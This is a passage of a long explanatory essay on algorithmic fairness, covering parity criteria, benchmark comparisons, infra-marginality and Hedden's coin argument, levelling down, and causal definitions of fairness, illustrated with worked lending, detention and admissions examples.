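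Exact equality can require lotteries. Suppose a lender can at best approve 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters in group B, but 90 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in group A. To equalise both rates, it has to make worse decisions about group A. One way is to decide two-sevenths of group A's applications by lottery, with a 55 percent chance of approval, which brings group A's rates to 80 and 30 percent but benefits nobody in group B. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 points made lotteries unnecessary.

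Cruz and Hardt's result covers equalized odds on large tabular datasets, and they leave images and text to later work. It also assumes that the decision maker may use each person's group. They argue that thresholds can handle many other criteria, but they did not test predictive parity, the criterion on which fairret's penalties struggled. The Error Parity options listed in ABCFair do not include predictive parity either.

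How hard it is to achieve equality also depends on which groups are compared. On the income task, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four racial groups. When Cruz and Hardt repeated the test with only the two largest groups, the violation was 0.16.

### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), ran 45,079 experiments on 14 combinations of dataset and prediction task, some of which used images of faces. They tested only methods that change how a model is trained. HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive feature, gave the best trade-off between performance and fairness, though few researchers had used it as a baseline. In most methods, the strength setting gave good control over the trade-off. The exception was adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a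 second network trained to predict the group.

They also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness, either because an ordinary model shows little bias on them or because the measured bias varies too much between runs. For German Credit, the gap in equalized odds by gender was 14 points, with a standard deviation of 12. Cruz and Hardt avoid that dataset. It is small and dates from the 1970s, and coding problems make it impossible to recover each person's sex.

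Whether a dataset shows bias also depends on the statistic. On the census employment task, Han and colleagues found that men and women differed by only 0.6 points in the positive rate and 0.9 points in the true positive rate, and they advise against using the task to study fairness. But their table also shows a gap of 10.8 points for equalized odds, nearly all of which must come from false positives. A method that equalises false positive rates therefore has a substantial gap to reduce on these data, even though positive rates are already almost equal.

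Data preparation can matter as much as the method. Han and colleagues collected results from five earlier papers and found that reported accuracies differed by up to 17 points on the Adult income dataset and 9 points on German Credit. They attribute this mainly to differences in how researchers cleaned and split the data, though the methods may account for some of it.

Differences of that size could easily hide the effects of the methods. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets that are combined with one or more sensitive features to make 136 scenarios. The team trained an untreated model and seven fairness methods on every scenario with five random splits, 5,440 models in total. Many of the methods changed the scores by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that small is good when the score is accuracy, but when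 the score is fairness it means the method had almost no effect.

No method consistently ranked first. Learning Fair Representations, adversarial debiasing and a method called Grid Search tended to rank well, but their positions varied widely. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Its tendency to rank well seems to conflict with the findings of both ABCFair and Cruz and Hardt, where it achieved fairness only with a large loss of accuracy.

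Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests were designed. Simson and colleagues compared each method with a simple untreated model, a logistic regression, without first bringing the methods to the same level of violation, so a method can rank well on fairness while giving up a lot of accuracy. They also reduced every sensitive feature to two groups and used many small datasets, the smallest with 118 records, where results vary more by chance. Their comparison shows what a developer might get from running standard tools with standard settings, while Cruz and Hardt's shows what is possible after training 1,000 models and choosing the best one.

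Simson and colleagues then tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics how well each method would work. For all seven methods, it mattered how easily a person's sensitive feature could be predicted from the other features. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others. A method that did well on a dataset where ethnicity is hard to predict from income and postcode may therefore do badly on one where it is easy to predict.

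*BiMi Sheets*, by Defrance and colleagues, calls this risk a "portability trap", in which a solution from one context is wrong for another. It proposes a standard information sheet for every method, covering choices such as its definition of fairness and where it intervenes. A lender could use these sheets to find methods that can equalise precision or work without knowing an applicant's race. The lender would still have to test those methods on its own data to find out which works best.

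## Do unequal statistics show unfairness, and do equal ones rule it out?

Ranking methods by their parity violations assumes that a smaller violation is fairer. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher separates two assumptions behind this practice. Auditors who read a gap as bias, as ProPublica did, assume that parity is necessary for fairness. Developers who train a model to reach parity assume that it is sufficient. Critics have produced counterexamples to both assumptions.

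### One standard, unequal error rates

Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. Group A has 50 defendants with a risk of 20 percent and 50 with a risk of 60 percent. Group B has 80 with a risk of 20 percent and 20 with a risk of 60 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have reoffended | 30 | 12 |
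| Detained, would not have reoffended | 20 | 8 |
| Released, reoffends | 10 | 16 |
| Released, does not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |
| Precision | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

The court applies the same standard to everyone, regardless of group. Even so, among people who would not reoffend, members of group A are three times as likely to be detained.

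Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates generally have this problem, known as infra-marginality. A court that detained people in group A at a risk of 40 percent but people in group B only at 60 percent would be applying a double standard, which would show in the cases near those thresholds (the margin). An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it also depends on how risk is spread within each group.

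Precision has the same defect. It is equal between the groups here only because everyone above the threshold has the same risk. If half of group A's high-risk defendants had a risk of 80 percent instead, precision would be 70 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore reject the statistics used by both sides in the COMPAS dispute.

Their case for a single threshold rests on costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs $c$ and preventing a crime is worth $b$, detaining a person with risk $r$ is worthwhile when $rb > c$, or $r > c/b$. The threshold is 50 percent if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention.

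To equalise false positive rates, the court would have to depart from that rule. It could detain 20 of group B's 80 low-risk defendants, chosen by lottery. Sixteen of them would not have reoffended, so the group's false positive rate would rise to 24/72, or 33 percent. The court would lock up 20 more people to prevent 4 crimes, and nobody in group A would benefit. Alternatively, it could release 33 of group A's 50 high-risk defendants, about 20 of whom would reoffend.

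Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same conflict in the Broward County data, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. They estimated each defendant's risk of such an arrest and assumed that jail was justified above a threshold of 25 percent. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to set the threshold at 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The preprint swaps these two figures, which contradicts its statement that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) White defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent would then go to jail without sufficient justification. If most violence happens within communities, Black residents would suffer most of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

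The model ranked Black defendants by risk about as accurately as it did white defendants, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75, so the gap did not mean that it predicted less well for Black defendants.

### What the argument takes for granted

A real court can only estimate risk. If arrest records overstate one group's offending, applying a single threshold to the estimates holds that group to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting outcomes less prone to the problem, such as arrests for violent crime.

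The same score can also mean different things in different groups. In Broward County, fewer than 50 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that used the same cut-off for both would be stricter with women. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the model should take sex into account.

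The single threshold also assumes that costs and benefits are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the decision maker's interests, such as profit. A lender's profit-maximising threshold treats applicants uniformly, but it is chosen to serve the lender's interests. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare across and within groups.

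People who agree about all the numbers can still disagree about what justifies detention. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If the crime a person would commit justifies detention, all the defendants who would not reoffend are equals, and it is unfair that their chances of detention are 33 percent in one group and 11 percent in the other. ProPublica's statistic fits this view. If the risk the court can know at the time justifies detention, people with the same risk are equals, and the court treats them alike by applying a single threshold.

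Anyone who takes the second view needs a different test. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure the share of people who get a different decision than they would under a single threshold on true risk. This share is zero under the court's original rule and 10 percent (20 of 200 people) after the lottery in group B. They prove that the share stays within a fixed margin of the model's error rate, so more accurate models tend to do better. But the margin in the detention example is 27 percentage points, which makes the guarantee weak.

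In experiments by Biswas and colleagues on income and medical data, stronger fairness constraints increased the measure. But nobody knew the true risks, so they used estimates from a model trained on all the features. Those estimates could reproduce the biases in the records.

Another test looks only at cases near the threshold. For example, a lender can compare repayment among the applicants it only just approved. If those in group B repay more often than those in group A, the lender is holding group B to a higher standard. This test avoids infra-marginality, but it discards most of the data and still relies on accurate repayment records. In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) relate this approach to their own work on calibration.

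### Hedden's coins and rooms

In the detention example, unequal base rates contribute to the gaps. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that even with equal base rates, a gap need not mean unfairness. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. Suppose each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Every coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm that predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5 is perfectly fair.
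3. This algorithm can violate all the statistical criteria in the literature except calibration within groups.
4. Therefore none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

Hedden defends the second premise by pointing out that the algorithm uses only the label, which is plainly relevant and is not a proxy for the room. No other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

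The third premise follows from arithmetic. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
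| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Room B has more close calls, so the algorithm makes more mistakes there. It simultaneously violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden checks.

Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, not whether someone uses the prediction unfairly. Hedden also grants that rooms differ from races, since nobody has a history of oppression because of their room, and the room has no influence on the coin. But one counterexample, however artificial, is enough for the first premise.

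A second version replaces the coins with real behaviour. It assigns defendants at random to two rooms and uses any perfectly calibrated model to estimate their risk of reoffending. The same gaps may appear between the rooms. Society may have treated some defendants unfairly, but the model is not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

Random assignment limits what we can learn about race from either version. In rooms of 20 people, chance can easily produce a gap like the one in the table. With thousands of people in each room, the rooms would be almost identical, so a large gap would be very unlikely. A large gap between large groups therefore suggests that something connects group membership with people's features, the records or the model's mistakes. Hedden's argument shows that this connection need not be unfairness in the model, but it doesn't show that unfairness is unlikely.

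### Replies to Hedden

Hedden makes an exception for calibration because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even this exception. It argues that we do not take a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to entail unfair bias, and that we should judge algorithms by the same standard.

Hedden also describes a hard case for calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the chance of heads is 10 percent for every coin in room A and 30 percent for every coin in room B. A calibrated algorithm would have to score people by their room, though many people think fairness forbids using group membership. Hedden would rather give up that prohibition than calibration.

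Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes the criteria differently from Hedden. Hellman argues that equal precision concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act, and therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the mistakes tend to go against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Hellman treats this difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself.

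This is compatible with Hedden's conclusion, since Hedden accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. But infra-marginality also affects Hellman's ratio. In the detention example, the ratio is 1.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, although the court applies the same standard to both groups. Hellman acknowledges that the measure can mislead.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, challenge the step from coins to defendants. Their reply also has several premises:

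1. Some predictions about a person use only that person's own data, while others use data about other people.
2. The coin labels are of the first kind, because each describes one coin.
3. COMPAS and most machine learning are of the second kind. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times and count the crimes, so developers study other defendants.
4. The two kinds of prediction differ morally.
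5. A criterion that is unnecessary for one kind may still be necessary for the other.

To support the fourth premise, they compare two models that a car insurer could use to set a driver's premium. One learns only from that driver's own record, and the other learns from many drivers, including people of similar age. The second seems to treat the driver as an example of a type, which conflicts with a principle that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Other moral reasons, such as preventing serious harm, can override this claim. But perhaps they do so only if mistakes harm different groups proportionately, and a criterion such as equalized odds might define what is proportionate.

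Viganò and colleagues identify a gap in the argument, but they do not show that any particular criterion is necessary. They say only that Hedden has given no reason to rule the criteria out. The fourth premise is also disputed. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom they discuss, argues that even individual evidence depends on generalisations.

Hedden's second version poses a further difficulty. The scores there could come from a model trained on thousands of other people, yet it would still be odd to call the model unfair to people in room B. Viganò and colleagues could answer that races, unlike rooms, are morally important, but their argument would then depend on the groups' moral importance, and the source of the data would matter less.

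Someone who treats a gap in error rates as proof of unfairness must therefore assume either that a fair world with accurate records would show the same spread of risk in each group, or that people with the same future conduct are owed equal error rates whatever their risk. The example of the two rooms shows that groups with equal base rates can still differ in their spread of risk. Someone who dismisses the gap must assume that the recorded differences in risk are real, that the model measures them equally well for each group, and that risk is the right basis for the decision. Error rates alone do not establish any of these assumptions.

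### Parity by making people worse off

A court that detained everybody would have a false positive rate of 100 percent in every group. This would satisfy false positive parity, but innocent people would still have good reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. A comparative complaint is that someone else was treated better, and parity can address only that kind.

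Levelling down means reaching equality by harming the better-off group without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made it their main criticism of fair machine learning in 2023. The evidence on how often it happens is mixed. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier studies of image and language tasks found that fairness methods harmed the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. In one of those studies, the methods reduced performance for every group.

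Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in tabular data, the kind that lenders and courts mostly use. They ran each of eight methods 20 times on each of 32 tasks involving income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and health care. They compared how often each group received the favourable prediction with and without each method.

| Effect on the share who received the favourable prediction | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
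|---|---|---|
| Significant increase | 7% of cases | 64% of cases |
| No significant change | 41% | 33% |
| Significant decrease | 52% | 3% |

The unprivileged group mostly gained and the privileged group mostly lost, so levelling down was not the usual pattern. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, but the term is loose because the gains and losses did not cancel out. On average, a method that adjusts predictions towards equalized odds lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.4 points and raised the unprivileged group's by 4.4. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.6 points and raised the unprivileged group's by only 0.6, which comes close to levelling down.

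Some of these gains may do no good, as in the lending example, where some loans go to people who default. The unprivileged group's false positive rate rose significantly in 61 percent of cases.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best recent method to the unprivileged group only. That group gained, and the privileged group's results stayed the same. The overall share of favourable predictions was on average 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender with spare capital could do this, but an employer with ten vacancies could not, because every extra offer to one group would mean one fewer for the other.

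### Parity by changing who is selected

A group statistic counts people without regard to who they are. In the detention example, the court could lower group A's false positive rate by discarding information. Suppose it groups 33 of the high-risk defendants in group A together with all 50 low-risk ones and assigns each of them the average risk, 36 percent. All 83 fall below the threshold, so the court detains only the remaining 17. Group A's false positive rate drops to 11 percent, the same as group B's, and the scores are still calibrated. But the 17 people it detains are no more dangerous than the 33 high-risk defendants it releases.

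Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the Broward County risk estimates for Black defendants until false positive rates were equal. This lowered the AUROC for that group from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

The police could also produce parity without changing the model. If they arrested another 150 members of group A for minor offences, each with a 20 percent risk of reoffending, the court would release them all. Since 120 of them would not reoffend, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20/60 to 20/180, or 11 percent. The groups would then be equal on this statistic because the police had arrested more people from the group that looked disadvantaged. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about the policing of low-level drug crime.

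Coarse information can also hide discrimination. In redlining, US banks refused loans in neighbourhoods with many Black residents. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 70 percent chance of repaying, and every applicant's true chance is either 90 or 30 percent.

- In the north of the city, 80 applicants are Black and 20 are white. Half of each group have a 90 percent chance, so the average is 60 percent.
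- In the south, 20 applicants are Black and 80 are white. Three-quarters of each group have a 90 percent chance, so the average is 75 percent.

If the bank looks only at the neighbourhood, it approves everyone in the south and nobody in the north.

| | Neighbourhood only: Black | Neighbourhood only: white | Individual data: Black | Individual data: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
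| Precision | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected applicants who would repay | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Repayers approved | 24% | 83% | 79% | 88% |

The neighbourhood rule satisfies calibration, predictive parity and false omission parity, yet it rejects 40 Black applicants who each have a 90 percent chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel use cases like this to show that calibration gives little protection. But the error rates they distrust would have revealed the problem, as the last row of the table shows. Using individual data would narrow the gap among repayers from 59 points to 9.

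A model can satisfy calibration simply because people in different groups never share a score. DiCiccio and colleagues describe a lending model that predicts default and always scores men below 0.5 and women at 0.5 or above. Calibration requires men and women with the same score to default equally often, but no man and woman share a score, so the model meets the requirement whatever the true default rates are. To prevent this, DiCiccio and colleagues add the condition that a person with a higher score must have a higher expected outcome than someone in the other group with a lower score.

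Parity between two groups can also harm a smaller group within one of them. Biswas and colleagues warn that enforcing parity by race may disadvantage women of the advantaged race. In the detention example, if the 20 extra detainees in group B were all women, comparing A and B would not show it.

Biases can also cancel out. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the group's overall rate looks fair. To test for this, Ferrara breaks each prediction down into the contributions of individual features and trains a second model to predict the person's group from them. A success rate above chance would count as evidence of unequal treatment. This test may be too strict. The detention court would fail it simply because group A has more high-risk members, so a high-risk defendant is more likely to belong to that group.

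### Equal access and different answers

A system gives people more than decisions. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, for career advice. They wrote 30 requests and sent each one eight times, changing only whether the user self-described as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any request, so an audit of refusals would have shown no difference between groups.

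The team then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and measured how positive the answers sounded. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men (0.73) than with older US-born women (0.40). The paper describes these figures as hedging words per 100 words, but they look like averages per answer, since every one is a multiple of 1/30. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 answers to the younger men and 12 in 30 answers to the older women. Llama's answers sounded less positive for older immigrant women (0.55) than for younger immigrant men (0.75).

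These findings are weak evidence of bias. The team compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model, a total of 224 tests, and did not correct for the number of tests. If identity made no difference, about 11 would be expected to fall below the usual 5 percent significance level by chance. The tables of the largest gaps contain three that do. Each model also answered each version only once, so the results don't show how much its wording would vary between repeated answers to the same version. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the results exploratory. It is also unclear whether hedging is a disadvantage, since cautious career advice may be better. The design still shows how an audit could look for differences that a refusal rate doesn't measure.

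### The institution around the model

Even a complete set of output statistics would leave out much of what affects people. Mitchell and colleagues observe that much of the technical work takes as given the policy goal, the people subject to the decision, and the available options. A court that can only detain or release people has to weigh safety against liberty. If it could also offer supervised release, it might detain fewer people from every group, but comparing groups would not reveal that option. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of objection when it asked whether the city should be screening applicants by algorithm at all.

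Selbst and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2019, arguing that fairness research tends to study the model alone and leave out the people and institutions that use it. They called this the "framing trap". (The "portability trap" in *BiMi Sheets* comes from the same paper.) For example, a judge may follow a risk score for one defendant and override it for another, so equal scores need not lead to equal treatment. Buyl and De Bie, two of ABCFair's creators, surveyed such criticisms in 2024 and concluded that some of the limitations are inherent in the technical approach, so better mitigation methods would not remove them.

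Hedden argues that if a fair prediction has unjust consequences, the best remedy may lie outside the model. He compares this with a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, which may deal with both traffic and inequality better than a complicated set of exemptions. But a company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax system. If nobody can or will act elsewhere, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to modify a fair model or stop using it.

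### A gap as a reason to investigate

Few of these objections are reasons to stop computing the statistics. Fleisher proposes treating parity as possible evidence of fairness and a gap as possible evidence of unfairness. The strength of this evidence depends on the task and on what developers, experts and affected people know about it. Raghavan and Kim take a similar view of comparisons between selection rates in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They regard the four-fifths rule as a crude test that flags some practices needlessly and misses others that deserve scrutiny.

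On this approach, the gap between false positive rates of 33 and 11 percent would prompt further questions. Do the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct? Do people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups? Does the court use the same risk threshold for detaining people in both groups? Has anyone left out information that would separate low-risk from high-risk members of group A? If the answers revealed no problem, the gap would reflect a real difference in risk, and narrowing it by changing the thresholds would mean detaining low-risk people or releasing high-risk ones.

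An investigator should be equally cautious about parity. The redlining bank passes a test of equal precision, but its approval rates of 20 and 80 percent would raise suspicion, and its treatment of repayers would strengthen that suspicion. Each statistic misses different problems, so an audit is more informative if it reports several, even when the developer has good reason to equalise only one.

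## Causal definitions of fairness

Output statistics do not show whether a gap between groups comes from policing, from a model that uses race, or from a real difference in risk. Some researchers therefore define fairness in terms of causes. Applying such a definition requires a model of what causes what.

### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may directly affect. A structural causal model adds equations that calculate each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, an analyst replaces its equation with that value and recalculates everything downstream. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing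 arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, and a score for sportiness in place of colour, the model might be

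$$X = 2S + U, \qquad Y = 100\,U.$$

$S$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and half of all drivers are members. $X$ is the car's sportiness, and $Y$ is the driver's yearly accident cost in dollars. $U$ is the driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe. Aggressiveness has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 in both groups.

If the insurer predicts costs from the car alone, the best straight-line fit is $100 + 50X$ dollars. A group member whose car scores 5 therefore pays $350. Three steps show what the same person would have paid outside the group:

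1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Here $U = 5 - 2 = 3$.
2. Action: change the sensitive feature, setting $S$ to 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate the rest. The car now scores 3, and the premium is $250.

The driver's expected cost is $300 in both cases, so the extra $100 is due to group membership alone. The insurer didn't use group membership, but the car served as a proxy for it. If the insurer uses both the car and the group, the best fit becomes $100(X - 2S)$, and the driver pays $300 either way. In this example, using the sensitive feature makes the unfair premiums fair.

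A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible output $y$,

$$P(f_{S\leftarrow s}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(f_{S\leftarrow s'}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s).$$

The left side is the chance of output $y$ given the person's actual group $s$, and the right side is the chance if the group had been $s'$. Both sides use what the person's actual features reveal about $U$. The definition compares a person with their own counterfactual self, rather than with another person who has similar features. For example, a driver outside the group whose car is scored 5 has an aggressiveness of 5 and should pay $500, while a group member with the same car should pay $300.

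A developer can guarantee counterfactual fairness by using only variables that the sensitive feature does not affect. Many problems have few such variables, so Kusner and colleagues usually estimate the background factors and base predictions on those. They used this method to predict first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 US law students. A model with all the features had a typical error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The team had to assume that one of its own causal models was true to check whether the first two models were fair.

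Counterfactual fairness can rule out even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows. Suppose prejudiced employers reject members of one group, who then default on loans because they have no income. A lender that predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness, because some of the people who defaulted would have had jobs and repaid if they had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues would have the lender rely on qualifications instead, but they acknowledge that banks may find it unfair to bear the cost of other people's discrimination.

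### Allowing some paths and blocking others

Path-specific fairness blocks only the influences that someone judges unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which race affects the educational opportunities of college applicants. Those opportunities raise test scores both by improving applicants' preparation and directly, for instance through test coaching. A college might accept the influence through preparation but not through coaching.

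Suppose opportunities have a value of 4 in the advantaged group and 2 in the disadvantaged group. Preparation is the applicant's effort plus 10 times opportunities, and the test score is preparation plus 5 times opportunities. An applicant from the disadvantaged group has an effort of 30.

| | Actual | Group changed on every path | Group changed on the coaching path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 50 | 70 | 50 |
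| Test score | 60 | 90 | 70 |

Belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers this applicant's score by 30 points, 20 through weaker preparation and 10 through less coaching. If the college blocks only the effects of coaching and of its own use of race, it can admit advantaged applicants from 65 points and disadvantaged ones from 55. The lower threshold is itself an effect of race on the decision, and it exactly offsets the effect of less coaching. Full counterfactual fairness would require the thresholds to differ by 30 points.

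### Splitting a gap into three parts

Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template that needs less detail than a full graph. It divides variables into the sensitive feature, the outcome, mediators that the sensitive feature may affect, and confounders that are associated with the sensitive feature but not affected by it. In their version of the COMPAS data, prior offences are a mediator and age is a confounder. The gap between two groups has a direct part, an indirect part through the mediators, and a spurious part through the confounders.

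Suppose a lender's approval rate starts at 20 percent and rises by 10 percentage points for members of group A, 40 for applicants with steady jobs and 20 for applicants over the age of 40. In group A, 70 percent have steady jobs and 60 percent are over 40. In group B, the figures are 50 and 40 percent. Discrimination by employers causes the difference in jobs, but group membership does not cause the difference in age. The approval rates differ by 22 points, and changing one factor at a time attributes 10 of these to group membership itself, 8 to jobs and 4 to age.

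| Applicants | How the lender treats them | Jobs they have | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | As group B | Their own | 48% |
| Group B | As group A | Their own | 58% |
| Group B | As group A | Those they would have had in group A | 66% |
| Group A | As group A | Their own | 70% |

The direct part is 10 points, the indirect part 8 and the spurious part 4. In general,

$$P(f_A \mid A) - P(f_B \mid B) = \underbrace{P(f_{A,W_B} \mid B) - P(f_B \mid B)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{P(f_A \mid B) - P(f_{A,W_B} \mid B)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{P(f_A \mid A) - P(f_A \mid B)}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

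The letter after the bar is people's actual group. $P(f_A \mid B)$ is the approval rate members of group B would have if they had belonged to group A, and the subscript $W_B$ means that they keep their own jobs. The middle terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the gap.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) connects this split, which Zhang and Bareinboim derived in 2018, with the legal idea of business necessity. Each part of the gap must be zero unless there is an accepted business reason for it. If a steady job is such a reason but age is not, a fair lender may keep a gap of 8 points. Demographic parity requires a gap of zero, which a lender could reach unfairly by deducting 12 points for membership of group A instead of adding 10. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 48 percent. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no overall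 gap almost never makes the separate parts zero.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes two fairness criteria, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It also describes two situations that have different causal structures but the same joint distribution of group, score and outcome. Any criterion that depends only on this distribution gives the same result for both situations, so it misses the causal difference between them.

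In a lending version, $S$ is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and $Y$ is $+1$ for repayment and $-1$ for default. Each group contains half of the applicants.

The first lender knows an applicant's group, $S$, and a measure of financial activity, $X_2$. In group $+1$, 88 percent repay, and in group $-1$, 12 percent do, so the odds of repayment given group alone are $e^{2S}$. Financial activity equals $Y$ plus normal noise with variance 1, so observing it multiplies the odds by $e^{2X_2}$. The combined odds are $e^{2(S+X_2)}$, so the best score is $R = S + X_2$. Two people with the same financial activity get scores 2 points apart if they belong to different groups.

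The second lender uses only income, $X_3$, and the odds of repayment are $e^{2X_3}$ in both groups. Incomes in each group are a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1. In group $+1$, 88 percent of people come from a distribution centred on 2 and 12 percent from one centred on 0. In group $-1$, 88 percent come from a distribution centred on $-2$ and 12 percent from one centred on 0. The best score is $R = X_3$.

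The first lender's score is also $S + Y$ plus noise. In group $+1$ it is centred on 2 for the 88 percent who repay and on 0 for the 12 percent who default, which is the same mixture as the second lender's. The two lenders' mixtures also match in group $-1$. At any score $R$, the odds of repayment are $e^{2R}$ for both lenders. If each approves everyone with a score above 0, both produce the following table.

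| | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 92% | 8% |
| Repayers approved | 98% | 50% |
| Defaulters approved | 50% | 2% |
| Precision | 94% | 75% |

The first lender profiles by group, and the second treats people with equal incomes equally. To satisfy equalized odds, both would subtract $S$ from their scores. The first would then judge people only on their financial record, while the second would start treating people with equal incomes differently because of their group.

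Even with access to the features, an auditor has to decide which people to compare. A single dataset could contain both measures, with $X_3 = X_2 + S$. The score then passes conditional demographic parity if the auditor compares people with the same income, and fails if the auditor compares people with the same financial activity. Which comparison is appropriate depends on what the features mean and how they arise.

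A measure of the direct effect would tell the two lenders apart. Full counterfactual fairness might not, because it rejects both scores if group membership causes the differences in repayment and income. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, distinguishes detecting a disparity, which statistical measures do well, from explaining it, which they cannot do even with unlimited data.

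### Berkeley's admissions

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Many textbooks use a version of the data that covers the six largest departments.

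| Department | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
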